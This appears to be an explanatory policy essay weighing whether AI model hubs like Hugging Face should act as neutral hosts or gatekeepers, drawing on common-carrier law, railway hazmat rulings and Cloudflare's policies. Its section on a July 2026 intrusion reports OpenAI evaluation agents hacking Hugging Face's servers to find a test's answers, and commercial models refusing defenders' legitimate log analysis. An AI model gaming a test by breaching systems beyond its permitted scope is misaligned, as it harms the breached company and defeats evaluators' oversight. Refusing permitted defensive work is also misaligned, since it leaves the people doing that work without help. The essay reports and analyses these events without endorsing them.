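# Should AI Model Hubs Be Neutral Hosts or Gatekeepers?

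## What model hubs do and the two roles proposed for them

A model hub is a website where people upload, find and download trained AI models, and often run them too. Users mainly upload a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. Hubs also carry datasets and small demonstration apps, and anything shared on a hub, including a model, is called an artifact. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, treat upload by third parties as the defining feature of a hub. By that definition, the image generator Midjourney is not a hub, because its customers can query its models but cannot add their own.

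Hugging Face is the largest general-purpose hub. It started in New York in 2016 as a language-technology company that built chatbots, and later turned to hosting models. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy it. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), said the hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. Gorwa and Veale counted just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023; the analyst firm theCUBE Research put the number of public ones at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. Figures for datasets range from 500,000 in Huang's announcement to 1.5 million in Hugging Face's own documentation. Most of the models get very few downloads. In a March 2026 report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all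 downloads.

The other hubs are smaller or do something else as well. GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is a software development site that also hosts models. Google owns Kaggle. Civitai, a US start-up backed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, specialises in models that generate images. The Chinese technology group Alibaba runs ModelScope.

Two roles have been proposed for the companies that run model hubs. A neutral host carries every lawful artifact on equal terms and does not judge how hazardous it is. This role is modeled on the common carrier, a business such as a railway or telephone company that must serve all comers on equal terms. The analogy is loose. Hugging Face's first terms of service, which Gorwa and Veale date to May 2021, let the company remove anything that concerned it "at our sole discretion", a freedom no common carrier has. A gatekeeper decides which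 artifacts to host, restrict or remove based on how hazardous they are. Under either role the hub takes down illegal material, so the dispute is over lawful models that could do serious harm.

### The services a hub combines

A hub provides several services, and what "equal terms" means depends on the service. A rule that makes sense for one can be meaningless for another.

Storage is the hub service most like freight, and a neutral host would charge the same for the same number of bytes, whatever they encode. Hugging Face stores files in repositories, which are folders with a version history. Its *Storage limits* page lists "best-effort" public space for free accounts, up to 10 terabytes for personal paid accounts, and extra space at $12 per terabyte a month, falling to $10 for the largest package. Hugging Face mostly charges equally, but it makes exceptions for work it considers valuable.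 It awards extra space case by case to open-source projects that can show downloads, likes or citations. In August 2026 it roughly tripled the allowance of Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to nearly two petabytes and lifted the standard limits on the institute's traffic (Ai2, 2026). These exceptions depart from equal terms, but they are not gatekeeping, because Hugging Face doesn't base them on hazard.

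Search is different because a list has to put something at the top. Hugging Face hosts about three million models, so a model that can't be found through search is in effect available only to people who already have the link. In May 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a "Base only" switch to its models page, which hides every model derived from another one. The switch hides models with safeguards removed, meaning copies altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests (usually labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated"), but it also hides a version of the same model adapted to summarise medical notes. Rankings involve choices too. Since February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), benchmark datasets on the hub can carry leaderboards and model pages can show test scores. The staff chose a test built by Ai2 as their standard for models that read scanned documents. Neutrality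 in search and rankings can require at most that the criteria be public and apply to every model alike. A hub could also store a model but leave it out of search without breaking a promise of neutral storage.

Many visitors to Hugging Face never download a model and instead use Spaces, apps that run models in the browser on hardware the hub provides. Graphics processors are scarce, so the hub rations them. Its *Subscribe to Pro* offers eight times the normal quota and the highest priority in the queue for $9 a month. Neutrality here would mean one set of queueing rules for all apps. But the hub is more involved in running a model than in storing one, because it supplies the computation for each output. It can also withdraw that computation and leave the file up. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, considered doing this in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber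 had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Gorwa and Veale report that Delangue was at first willing to keep the model up if its author added disclaimers and disabled the browser demo. The staff later blocked all access to the model.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. For paid inference, Hugging Face passes customers' requests to outside companies that sell this service. By default it selects the fastest provider available, according to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*, and it bills the customer what the provider charges. Neutrality therefore applies to both the models and the companies competing to run them. Hugging Face also has less control over which models are offered this way than it does elsewhere, because a model is available only if some provider has decided to serve it.

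The last service is gated access, which lets visitors download a model's files only after they accept terms or get approval. Hugging Face explains that the model's author turns this feature on, so the hub itself is not the gatekeeper. Users often need only agree to share a username and email address with the author, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and uses open models. For Meta's Llama models, applicants must accept a licence and then wait for a review that can take a few days, according to *Hugging Face*, Meta's page of download instructions. A neutral host would let every author choose whether to use gating, while a gatekeeping hub could make it a condition of hosting.

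### Hazardous to whom

Some model files can run code when a program loads them, so an attacker can hide malware in what looks like an ordinary model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) compared how hubs deal with this risk. Hugging Face automatically scans every upload for viruses, dangerous code in the model file, and passwords or keys left in by mistake. It also runs scanners from outside security firms. ModelScope does no scanning of its own. No hub in the comparison fully isolates the custom code that some models run as they load.

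A hub can do all this scanning and still be a neutral host in the sense used here. Scanning protects the hub's own customers from infected files they did not ask for, and it checks what a file does when opened, without predicting what the customer will do afterwards.

The other kind of hazard harms a third party, while the customer gets what they wanted. Civitai's users post requests for files they would like others to make. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* describes an analysis by researchers at Stanford and Indiana University, which found that 86% of the requests for deepfakes were for LoRAs, small add-on files that let an image model produce things its training did not cover. A virus scanner would not flag such a file. The person harmed is the one in the pictures, who may never have heard of Civitai. The dispute between neutral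 hosting and gatekeeping concerns hazards to third parties, and from here on "hazard" means that kind.

### Content and tool at once

Models are harder to moderate than posts or scientific papers because a model is a file of numbers, and a moderator learns almost nothing by reading it. A further difficulty, according to Gorwa and Veale, is that a model can contain content and is also a tool.

A model contains content because it memorises some of its training data. Researchers test for this by giving a language model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had memorised at least 1% of its training data by that measure. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model which readily reproduces an illegal text or image is much like a compressed file containing it, and that few people would want the law to treat the two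 differently. They distinguish this from what they call semantic reconstruction, where the output matches nothing in the training data but conveys the same thing. Examples are a picture in a living artist's style, a recognisable voice speaking words its owner never spoke, and a biography assembled from scattered facts about a private person. A hub may not learn that a model can do this until many people are using the model.

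A neutral host still has to know what is lawful. Gorwa and Veale point to the UK's law on indecent images of children, which covers data "capable of conversion" into a realistic computer-made image. Some image generators could fall under that wording. To comply, even a hub that does not want to judge hazards would have to consider what a model can produce.

Many models are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Researchers can use a model that writes convincing hate speech to build a detector for it, but others can use the same model to flood a forum. Models can also cause harm on a larger scale than individual posts. One abusive image distresses the people who see it, whereas someone can connect a model to automated accounts and produce such images without limit. Someone can also adapt an unobjectionable general-purpose model into a harmful version, and then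 it is far from obvious which of the two uploads the hub should worry about.

### Three grounds for acting on a model

Gorwa and Veale set out three grounds on which a hub could base its decisions: the use the developer intended, misuse the hub knows about, and the use that the model's capabilities make likely. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility that does not depend on fault).

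The answers can differ widely. Suppose a user uploads EchoVoice, a hypothetical model that can speak any text in a person's voice from a twenty-second recording. Its page presents it as an aid for patients who are losing their speech.

A moderator who judges models by intended use reads EchoVoice's title and description, finds a medical purpose, and leaves it up. If the identical file had been named "Scam Caller", the moderator would have removed it the same day.

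If known misuse is the test for removal, EchoVoice also stays until someone, such as the police, shows the hub that fraudsters used it to imitate a woman's son on the telephone. The developer's good intentions then no longer settle the matter. The hub has to decide whether one proven fraud among 100,000 downloads is enough to remove the model, or whether it takes fifty. Removal also doesn't affect the copies people already have.

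On EchoVoice's first day, before anyone has come to harm, the hub might restrict it only because of how people are likely to use it. The moderator has to predict what people will do with a tool that imitates strangers this well, and how bad the results would be. The prediction may be wrong, but if it is right, it applies equally to every other voice-cloning model of similar quality on the site, however reputable the uploader.

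Gorwa and Veale consider intended use the easiest of these for a hub to apply, because the other two require monitoring the outside world or foreseeing events, and both are expensive. But it depends on what developers choose to write on the model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, which found training data disclosed for 14%, any mention of bias for 18% and a named licence for 32%. These figures do not directly measure statements of intended use, but documentation this sparse is unlikely to help a moderator much. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a fuller "safety card", which would record what a model was derived from, where its safety training came from and how it performed in safety tests. That would also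 help hubs judge likely use, at least where the uploader is honest. A dishonest uploader could still describe a model like "Scam Caller" as if it were EchoVoice, and presumably would.

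## The case for neutral hosting

Supporters of neutral hosting think a private company should not predict, on everyone else's behalf, what strangers will do with a model like EchoVoice. They would leave misuse to the police and the courts. Their argument comes partly from common carrier law and partly from the customs of open science. Since July 2026 they have also had an example from Hugging Face itself, whose staff turned to an open-weight model to investigate a break-in.

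### What a carrier owes its customers

A common carrier must serve everyone, including people it despises. A Pennsylvania court wrote in 1944 that carriers and utilities "are not the censors of public or private morals". Volokh (2021), in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, gives modern American examples. UPS and FedEx cannot refuse to ship an extremist publisher's books. Verizon cannot cancel the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting line, even if the Klan advertises the number and Verizon knows what it is for. Volokh, a law professor, supports the rule because he thinks neither a government agency nor a large company should decide which ideas are put at a disadvantage in public debate.

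The duty also covers some customers whom the carrier suspects of crime. Volokh cites rulings from 1949 and 1957 that stopped telephone companies from cutting people off merely on suspicion of using the line for something illegal, such as gambling. Hubs face a similar problem, because a voice-cloning model, like a telephone, has both lawful and unlawful uses. Carriers can still get into trouble over unlawful cargo. In 2013 UPS forfeited $40 million in shipping payments from illicit online pharmacies.

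Lawyers disagree about why the duty exists. The usual explanation is that customers had nowhere else to go. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Christopher Yoo on Regulating Social Media Platforms as "Common Carriers"*, gives the classic example of a single railway between two towns when the alternative was a horse-drawn wagon. Such a railway could ruin a business by refusing its freight.

Yoo (2024) argues in *What's in a Name?* that this explanation is historically wrong. Neither English common law nor nineteenth-century American railway regulation made carriers' duties depend on monopoly. The legal scholar Bruce Wyman proposed that condition in 1904, and other scholars soon objected. Inns, taxis and trucking firms have had carriers' duties despite plenty of competition. The only test Yoo accepts is "holding out", which means that a business presents itself as serving everyone without bargaining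 case by case.

Whether a hub owes the duty depends on which account is right. If the duty comes from monopoly, Hugging Face might owe it because of its size, whatever its terms of service say. If it comes from holding oneself out as open to all, a tiny hub that advertised itself that way would owe it, while Hugging Face, whose first terms let it remove whatever it chose, probably would not. Yoo accepts that a firm can escape the duty by choosing what to carry. Volokh disagrees, at least where a legislature has imposed the duty. The Supreme Court held in 1873 that a railway could not contract out of its obligation to take care of its customers' property, and Volokh sees no reason why a platform's terms of service should let it escape its duty either.

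### Extending the duty to online platforms

In April 2021 the Supreme Court disposed of a case about whether Donald Trump, while president, could block critics on Twitter. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the outcome but wrote a separate opinion in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ* (2021). Trump had blocked a few people from replying to him, whereas Twitter had removed Trump from the site under terms that let it remove anyone "at any time for any or no reason". Thomas considered such concentrated private control over speech unprecedented, and looked for a remedy in old doctrines that limit a company's right to exclude. He found "a fair argument" that some platforms are similar enough to common carriers to be regulated like them. The opinion was not binding, and *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*, a post on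 Eric Goldman's blog that reproduces the passage, objected that the doctrines had nothing to do with the case before the Court.

Volokh's version is more careful, and it fits hubs better because he considers a platform's functions separately. A platform hosts when it delivers an author's posts to people who choose to visit the author's page or subscribe to it, and recommends when it chooses what to show people who did not ask. It also manages conversations, for example by removing spam from comments. Volokh finds the case for a carrier's duty strongest for hosting and weakest for recommendation, where a platform acts much like a newspaper editor. On a hub, storage would count as hosting, and a staff-chosen leaderboard as recommendation.

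Volokh's reasons for singling out hosting also apply to model files. Storage is close to unlimited, and deleting a handful of pages does little to help readers find what they want. No one reads Facebook from beginning to end, as some people read a newspaper. He observes that terrible books do not stop him from reading good ones. Likewise, someone who downloads a medical model from Hugging Face is no worse off because "Scam Caller" is among the site's millions of other entries.

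But the person "Scam Caller" would hurt is not browsing the hub. Volokh has a partial answer. He writes that a telephone company has at least as much reason to worry about riots planned by phone as Facebook has to worry about riots planned on its pages, yet the law doesn't let the telephone company choose its callers by their opinions. A supporter of neutral hosting can make the same argument about voice cloning and leave the fraud to the police. The argument is weaker for models, though, because a hub can't disable a file on someone's laptop the way a telephone company can disconnect a convicted fraudster.

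Volokh's proposal is also narrower than neutral hosting. He would stop platforms from discriminating by viewpoint, but he treats other removals, such as a ban on all pornography, as legitimate. A hub that removed EchoVoice because of fraud would not be taking sides in a political debate, so a law based on his proposal would leave most hazard-based decisions alone. It could matter for a model like GPT-4chan, because someone might argue that the hub objected to the opinions in the output. Even for social media, Volokh calls his case tentative. His reasons for doubt include the value of private property, the chance that a few incidents have made people lose perspective, and the risk that regulation would entrench the largest companies. He allows that it might be best to leave things as they are.

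In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained why Texas was likely to lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The First Amendment protects a company that compiles other people's speech into its own product, even if the company accepts almost everything. A state cannot override the company's choices to get a better balance of opinions.

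This makes a law requiring hubs to be neutral harder to defend, but doesn't rule one out. The protection applies only where the company is expressing something. Kagan contrasted the feeds with earlier cases in which a shopping mall had to admit people handing out leaflets and law schools had to admit military recruiters. She suggested that passing on direct messages might also differ from curating a feed. A hub's list of trending models resembles a feed, while a repository reached through a colleague's link is more like a direct message. The hub's owner could reply that the whole collection expresses its view of what is fit to share. The Court did not consider model hubs, and either reading is arguable.

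Yoo, writing before that ruling, thought the common carrier label was useless anyway. Calling a company a common carrier does not remove its First Amendment rights, and in his view people use the label to make a new regulation seem long established. He also discusses the cases in which the Court upheld a requirement that cable companies carry local television stations, partly because the cable company controlled the only wire into the home. Model hubs have no such control, since a developer whom Hugging Face turns away can put the same file on another website, though possibly with a much smaller audience.

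All of these cases concern what an American government may force a company to do. Hugging Face could choose neutral hosting without any law, and the carrier analogy still gives it some reason to do so. People accept that the telephone company does not vet their calls, and most would be alarmed if it started.

### Hazardous freight on American railways

Telephone calls and parcels of books are fairly safe to carry, but US regulators have also forced railways to carry chlorine, a gas that can kill people who breathe it.

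In February 2009 the Union Pacific railway asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates railways, how far its duty to carry freight extended. US Magnesium, a Utah company, wanted to ship chlorine to customers in Louisiana and Texas, and Union Pacific had declined to quote a price. The journeys would average 1,900 miles (Surface Transportation Board, 2009) and pass through several large cities, including two that the government classed as high-threat urban areas. The railway argued that the customers could buy chlorine from closer suppliers, that the shipments were unsafe, and that carrying them might conflict with federal safety and security policy.

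Few supported Union Pacific's petition to decline hazardous materials. Watson reported in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* that the Department of Transportation and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) both sided with the shippers. One other railway, CSX, supported Union Pacific.

The Board ruled against the railway in June. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Decision on UP Petition* (2009) quotes the central passage, under which a railway must carry hazardous materials where "the appropriate agencies have promulgated comprehensive safety regulations". A railway may ask for stricter standards, but it must prove that the existing ones are inadequate in its circumstances. Union Pacific had not proved this. It had carried US Magnesium's chlorine to two of the disputed destinations within the previous two years, and the TSA had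 told the Board that existing measures dealt appropriately with the risk. The Board declined to replace the two agencies' judgement on safety with its own.

Two further rulings limited the terms Union Pacific could set for carrying these chemicals. The railway complained to Railway Age that the law obliged it to carry them and that doing so safely was expensive, so its prices should reflect the cost and the risk. The Surface Transportation Board capped its rates for US Magnesium on two routes at about three and a half times the variable cost of each shipment. The cap allowed a large margin but stopped the railway from setting rates high enough to drive the cargo away. In 2013 the Board also declined to approve terms that would have made shippers cover every liability not caused by Union Pacific's own negligence or fault, because it found the wording too broad and the railway's justification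 inadequate.

This is an encouraging precedent for supporters of neutral hosting. Union Pacific had to carry chlorine on request, but public agencies judged the danger and wrote the safety rules that the railway followed. A similar agency could sort AI models into three classes, letting anyone download the first, requiring identity checks for the second and banning public hosting of the third. Hugging Face could then treat all uploaders within a class alike, without having to form its own view of EchoVoice. If its staff thought the rules for a class were too lenient, they could take their evidence to the agency, as the Board invited Union Pacific to do.

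This precedent depends on regulation, however. The Board required the railway to carry chlorine because agencies had already written comprehensive rules for it, and no comparable rules exist for model weights. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from public use in 2026 after the US government placed export controls on them. But a one-off order against two closed models gives a hub no guidance on the thousands of files its users upload. Until there are comprehensive rules for model weights, a hub that cites the railway cases would be claiming a carrier's freedom not to judge what it carries, without the safeguards that made that freedom acceptable.

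The dangers also differ. Regulators worried that chlorine would escape in transit, through a crash or an attack. The buyers were known industrial customers, each shipment held a fixed quantity, and chlorine has the same properties everywhere. A model does its harm after delivery, and the person who receives it may be anonymous and can copy it without limit. That person can also retrain it, so a classification that was right for the original may be wrong for the new version. An agency for models would have to regulate the customers and the altered copies as well as the host, which is a much bigger job than setting design standards for tank cars.

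### Open science and its exceptions

Neutral hosting also grew out of the idea that science works best in public. The American sociologist Robert Merton described the norms of science in a 1942 essay. Discoveries belong to the whole community, and discoverers get credit for them but may not keep them secret. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who made it and subject every claim to organised scepticism.

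Applied to AI, these norms support publishing weights and hosting them on equal terms. Anyone with a model's weights can check the model directly instead of relying on the developer's technical report, as researchers did when they measured how much training text GPT-J had memorised. A hub open to all also gives an unknown student the same kind of page as Google, which fits Merton's view that a claim should be judged without regard to its source. Few universities can afford to train a large model, so most academic researchers can study one closely only if somebody else releases it.

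Most models on Hugging Face attract hardly anyone, so the benefit of public scrutiny, though real for a popular model like Llama, is mostly theoretical for them. The argument for scrutiny began with open-source software, where developers fix the security holes that researchers find and users install the fixes to protect themselves. But when a researcher finds that a model will help with fraud, a fraudster has no reason to install a safer version.

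In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on Open Science, which calls for access to scientific knowledge to be as open as possible. It also permits proportionate, justified restrictions on grounds that include human rights, national security, privacy and the protection of endangered species. For example, a biologist can publish a study of a rare orchid but withhold its location. By the same reasoning, a hub could refuse a model that puts people in danger and still be practicing open science, provided the refusal was justified and went no further than necessary. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that a hub must carry every lawful model. The Recommendation is addressed to states, though, and does not settle whether a private hub should make that decision.

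arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, is a useful comparison because nobody thinks of it as closed. It has never accepted everything. Volunteer moderators check whether a submission is a genuine scholarly contribution and whether it is in the right subject category, and they can move it or turn it down. Some new authors need an endorsement from an established one before they can post. An open repository can evidently refuse things without losing the trust of the people who use it.

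Moderators at arXiv mainly judge whether a paper is science, which is a different skill from judging whether it is dangerous. The biology server bioRxiv also screens submissions for health and biosecurity risks. Both have an advantage over a model hub because a moderator who is unsure about a paper can read it. The preprint servers are evidence against the claim that an open host must accept everything, but they give little reason to think a hub could judge the hazards of models well.

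### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the hub's data-processing system and made one of its machines run their code. They then collected passwords and access keys, and over a weekend they moved into several internal computer clusters. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models.

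At first Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had happened during an evaluation of its own models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and, according to Clubic, searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to Exame (2026). OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model.

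During the clean-up, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending real attack commands to the companies that run them. Those companies' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected, and the attackers' data and the stolen credentials never left the company's systems.

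Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones", in a post quoted by CNA. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, argued that the filters had damaged defensive security and that American models should not refuse tasks Chinese models perform. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, drew a more limited lesson, telling CNA that the labs should keep their safeguards but rethink who gets access to which capabilities. After the event, OpenAI did something like this by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users fuller access for security work.

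The episode is good evidence that a capable open-weight model can be valuable in an emergency, though it is a single case and the details come largely from the company involved. It also shows that keeping a model's weights private does not by itself keep the model under control, since the intruder belonged to a closed laboratory. It is much weaker evidence for neutral hosting, because GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model from a well-known developer, and a hub that screened out hazardous models might well have hosted it too.

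Whether a gatekeeping hub would have approved GLM-5.2 depends on how it screened models. GLM-5.2 would easily have passed a test of intended use. It would probably have passed a test of known misuse too, because it had come out only the month before. A test of likely use is harder to call, because the staff needed a model that would work through real attack code without refusing, and a cautious reviewer could have seen that as a reason to restrict it. The incident is therefore an argument against excluding every model that could help a hacker, but not against removing voice cloners built for fraud or requiring users to apply for access to GLM-5.2. An application requirement might have been tolerable in this case, since Hugging Face itself advises other companies to have a model vetted and ready before an attack begins.

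Hugging Face drew a more limited conclusion from the incident than some of its admirers did. It wrote in its disclosure that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", meaning models that companies run for their customers. It is hard to see how the incident could be an argument against a hub's filters if it is not one against a laboratory's.

### Hugging Face's position and the open-weights letter

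Delangue has since argued for openness more generally. Exame reported that at a conference in Miami on 4 November 2026, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe close to zero and presented open models as part of the answer to the industry's risks. The estimate is his personal opinion, and it doesn't address most of what a hub has to decide, because people can object to hosting a file made for producing deepfakes of a neighbour without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

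Irene Solaiman, who directs Hugging Face's public policy, said later that month that the company has to be permissive towards its contributors, even if a few troublemakers spoil things for everyone else. According to Clubic, which reported her remarks from a podcast, she believes the openness that makes a community like Hugging Face a target also makes it unusual. At least nine AI development platforms had reported intrusions in October alone. Solaiman fears that repeated attacks will push open platforms to restrict who can take part, for instance by letting only verified members publish models. Such restrictions would hurt independent researchers and hobbyists most. Hugging Face has so far responded with closer monitoring and tighter control of its network and its administrators' access keys.

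Solaiman was talking mostly about attacks on the hub and its users. A company can also be permissive about who uploads and still remove some of what they upload. Hugging Face's stated position is a strong presumption in favour of openness, which falls short of neutral hosting.

The broadest statement of the case is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent US government limits on open-weight models. The signatories include Hugging Face, its prospective owner Nvidia, GitHub, and Google, which owns Kaggle. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic is not on the list.

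The letter makes an economic case for open weights, which let a hospital or a small business adapt a model without training one from scratch, choose a cheap model for a simple job, and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The signatories also argue that open models improve safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, which is the lesson many people drew from GLM-5.2. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if the world relies on a few of them, each becomes a "single point of failure". Open models let many teams look for weaknesses and build protections.

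The signatories acknowledge the main drawback, which is that developers cannot control weights once they release them, and altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still conclude that prohibition is the wrong response and warn governments against premature restrictions.

The letter does not mention hubs, so using it to support neutral hosting takes an extra step. A government ban would make a model unlawful everywhere, while a hub's refusal leaves the developer free to publish elsewhere. Someone can oppose the ban and accept the refusal, just as they can oppose censorship without expecting every bookshop to stock every book. The extra step is easier to justify if one hub is so dominant that its refusal works almost like a ban.

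The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which a hub could use as a standard. It matches the ground that Gorwa and Veale call known misuse, and it rules out removing a model only because someone predicts harm. A hub that adopted the letter as its policy would host EchoVoice without conditions at first. It would reconsider once someone showed that fraudsters were using the model, but by then the fraudsters would have their own copies.

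## The case for gatekeeping

Supporters of gatekeeping want a hub to act before fraudsters download a model, and they give four reasons. The hub promotes and runs models as well as storing them. It can prevent some harms more easily than anyone else can. It benefits from the traffic that harmful models bring. And if it declines to judge models, the people harmed may never have visited the site. These reasons support different measures, from hiding a model from search results to refusing to store it.

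### Promoting and running models

Hugging Face promotes models as well as hosting them. It ranks them, lists the ones that are trending and lets visitors try many of them in the browser. Gorwa and Veale point out that hubs control how visible a model is and how easy it is to use, even when someone else uploaded it. Hugging Face also puts a "verified" badge on some organisations' pages. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, the badge confirms only who the organisation is, but a visitor could easily mistake it for a judgement on the files.

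Some of this help is automatic. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes the widgets on Hugging Face, boxes on a model's page where a visitor types a request and gets an image back. Hugging Face supplied the infrastructure and turned the widgets on by default for public models, although a model's owner could change the settings.

In June 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the most popular image-editing apps on Hugging Face, which calls its hosted apps Spaces. It gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same picture with her topless. Seven produced it, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of all the Spaces AI Forensics audited moderated their output at all, although Hugging Face's policies prohibit sexual images made without consent.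 Nine apps is a small sample, but they were among those a visitor was most likely to find.

A supporter of neutral hosting would answer that the hub treats every app alike, the app's owner chose to publish it, and the visitor typed the request. After Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one anonymous user similarly objected that "a model is a tool". On this view, whoever misuses the model is to blame.

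But several people can share the blame for one harm, and each person's share depends partly on whether they operated the tool. A print shop that prints forged banknotes for a customer is far more responsible than the shop that sold the printer, even if the customer brought the design. Running a Space is more like printing the banknotes, and storing a file is more like selling the printer. The argument therefore justifies removing undressing apps from Spaces and from the trending list, but a hub could do both and still offer the files for download.

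### Cloudflare and the chain of internet services

Cloudflare has argued publicly since 2017 about an older question, whether storage alone makes a company responsible for what it stores. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up delivery and absorbs attacks meant to knock sites offline, but for most customers it does not store the site.

In August 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, after the people behind it claimed that the company secretly shared their ideology. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* why he thought the decision was dangerous. He listed the businesses that help deliver a web page, including platforms, hosts, networks like Cloudflare, domain registrars, internet providers and browsers. Any of them could block content, and he asked which should. Cloudflare seemed a poor choice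 because a site it dropped would still exist, but would be slower and easier to attack. The first requests to drop the Daily Stormer came from hackers who wanted to take the site down themselves once Cloudflare no longer protected it.

Prince was blunter in an email to his staff. He wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and added, "No one should have that power" (quoted in Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, shared his concern. It noted that registrars and security services often have few competitors, and warned that "any tactic used now to silence neo-Nazis will soon be used against others", as Fortune (2017) reported.

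Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a forum where the suspect in a mass shooting in El Paso appears to have posted a statement just before the attack. Prince, in *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, called the forum lawless by design. He also admitted that the Daily Stormer had soon come back online through a competitor, and that its operators were boasting of more readers than ever. Dropping the site, he wrote, had solved Cloudflare's problem but not the internet's. He noted that European governments were starting to expect more from companies that organise and promote content, such as Facebook and YouTube, than from those that only transmit it.

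Cloudflare set out a general policy on 31 August 2022. Prince and Starzak, in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, divided the company's products into three groups:

- **Hosting**, where Cloudflare itself stores the content. It may remove malware, fraud, incitement to violence and other illegal or harmful material, and it tries to do so narrowly.
- **Security services**, which protect sites stored elsewhere. Cloudflare withdraws these for content that is illegal in the United States and for customers under sanctions, and otherwise waits for legal process.
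- **Core internet services**, such as looking up a site's address. Cloudflare usually fights even court orders here, because a block cannot easily stop at one country's border.

Prince and Starzak accepted that Cloudflare has "an obligation to restrict the content that we host ourselves", but they treated its security services differently. They compared those services to a telephone company, which does not cut people off for saying racist things, and they now thought Cloudflare had been wrong to drop the Daily Stormer and 8chan. After both decisions, the number of authoritarian governments asking Cloudflare to stop protecting human rights organisations rose, with many quoting the company's own justification back to it.

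Within days, Cloudflare faced a hard case under the policy. It blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had been making specific threats against people, because it believed that lives were in immediate danger and the police were moving too slowly. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince stressed that Cloudflare had never hosted the forum and asked readers not to treat the decision as a precedent. He wanted a mechanism for infrastructure companies to work quickly with legal authorities in an emergency, and said that none existed.

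Under this scheme a model hub is plainly a host, and it also organises and promotes models through its rankings. Cloudflare's arguments for neutrality therefore don't cover hubs. Volokh, who was concerned with public debate, took nearly the opposite view, that the case for a carrier's duty is strongest for hosting. Prince and Starzak were more concerned with how precisely a company can act. A host can delete one item, whereas a security company can only expose a whole site to attack. Their test seems better for hazardous models, because Hugging Face can remove one repository without affecting three million others. They also thought that the organisations closest to the content are best placed to judge it, and the hub is the only one between the uploader of "Scam Caller" and the people who download it.

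Cloudflare has a stake in the distinction between hosts and conduits. Its policy put the heaviest duties on hosting, which few of its customers used at the time, and the lightest on services that millions of them relied on. The distinction has some support in law. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* cites the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, both of which treat hosting differently from passing data along. But it doesn't settle what a hub should do with a dangerous model that is legal. Gorwa and Veale, writing in early 2024, thought hubs had fallen into a gap between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI.

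### Weights that nobody can recall

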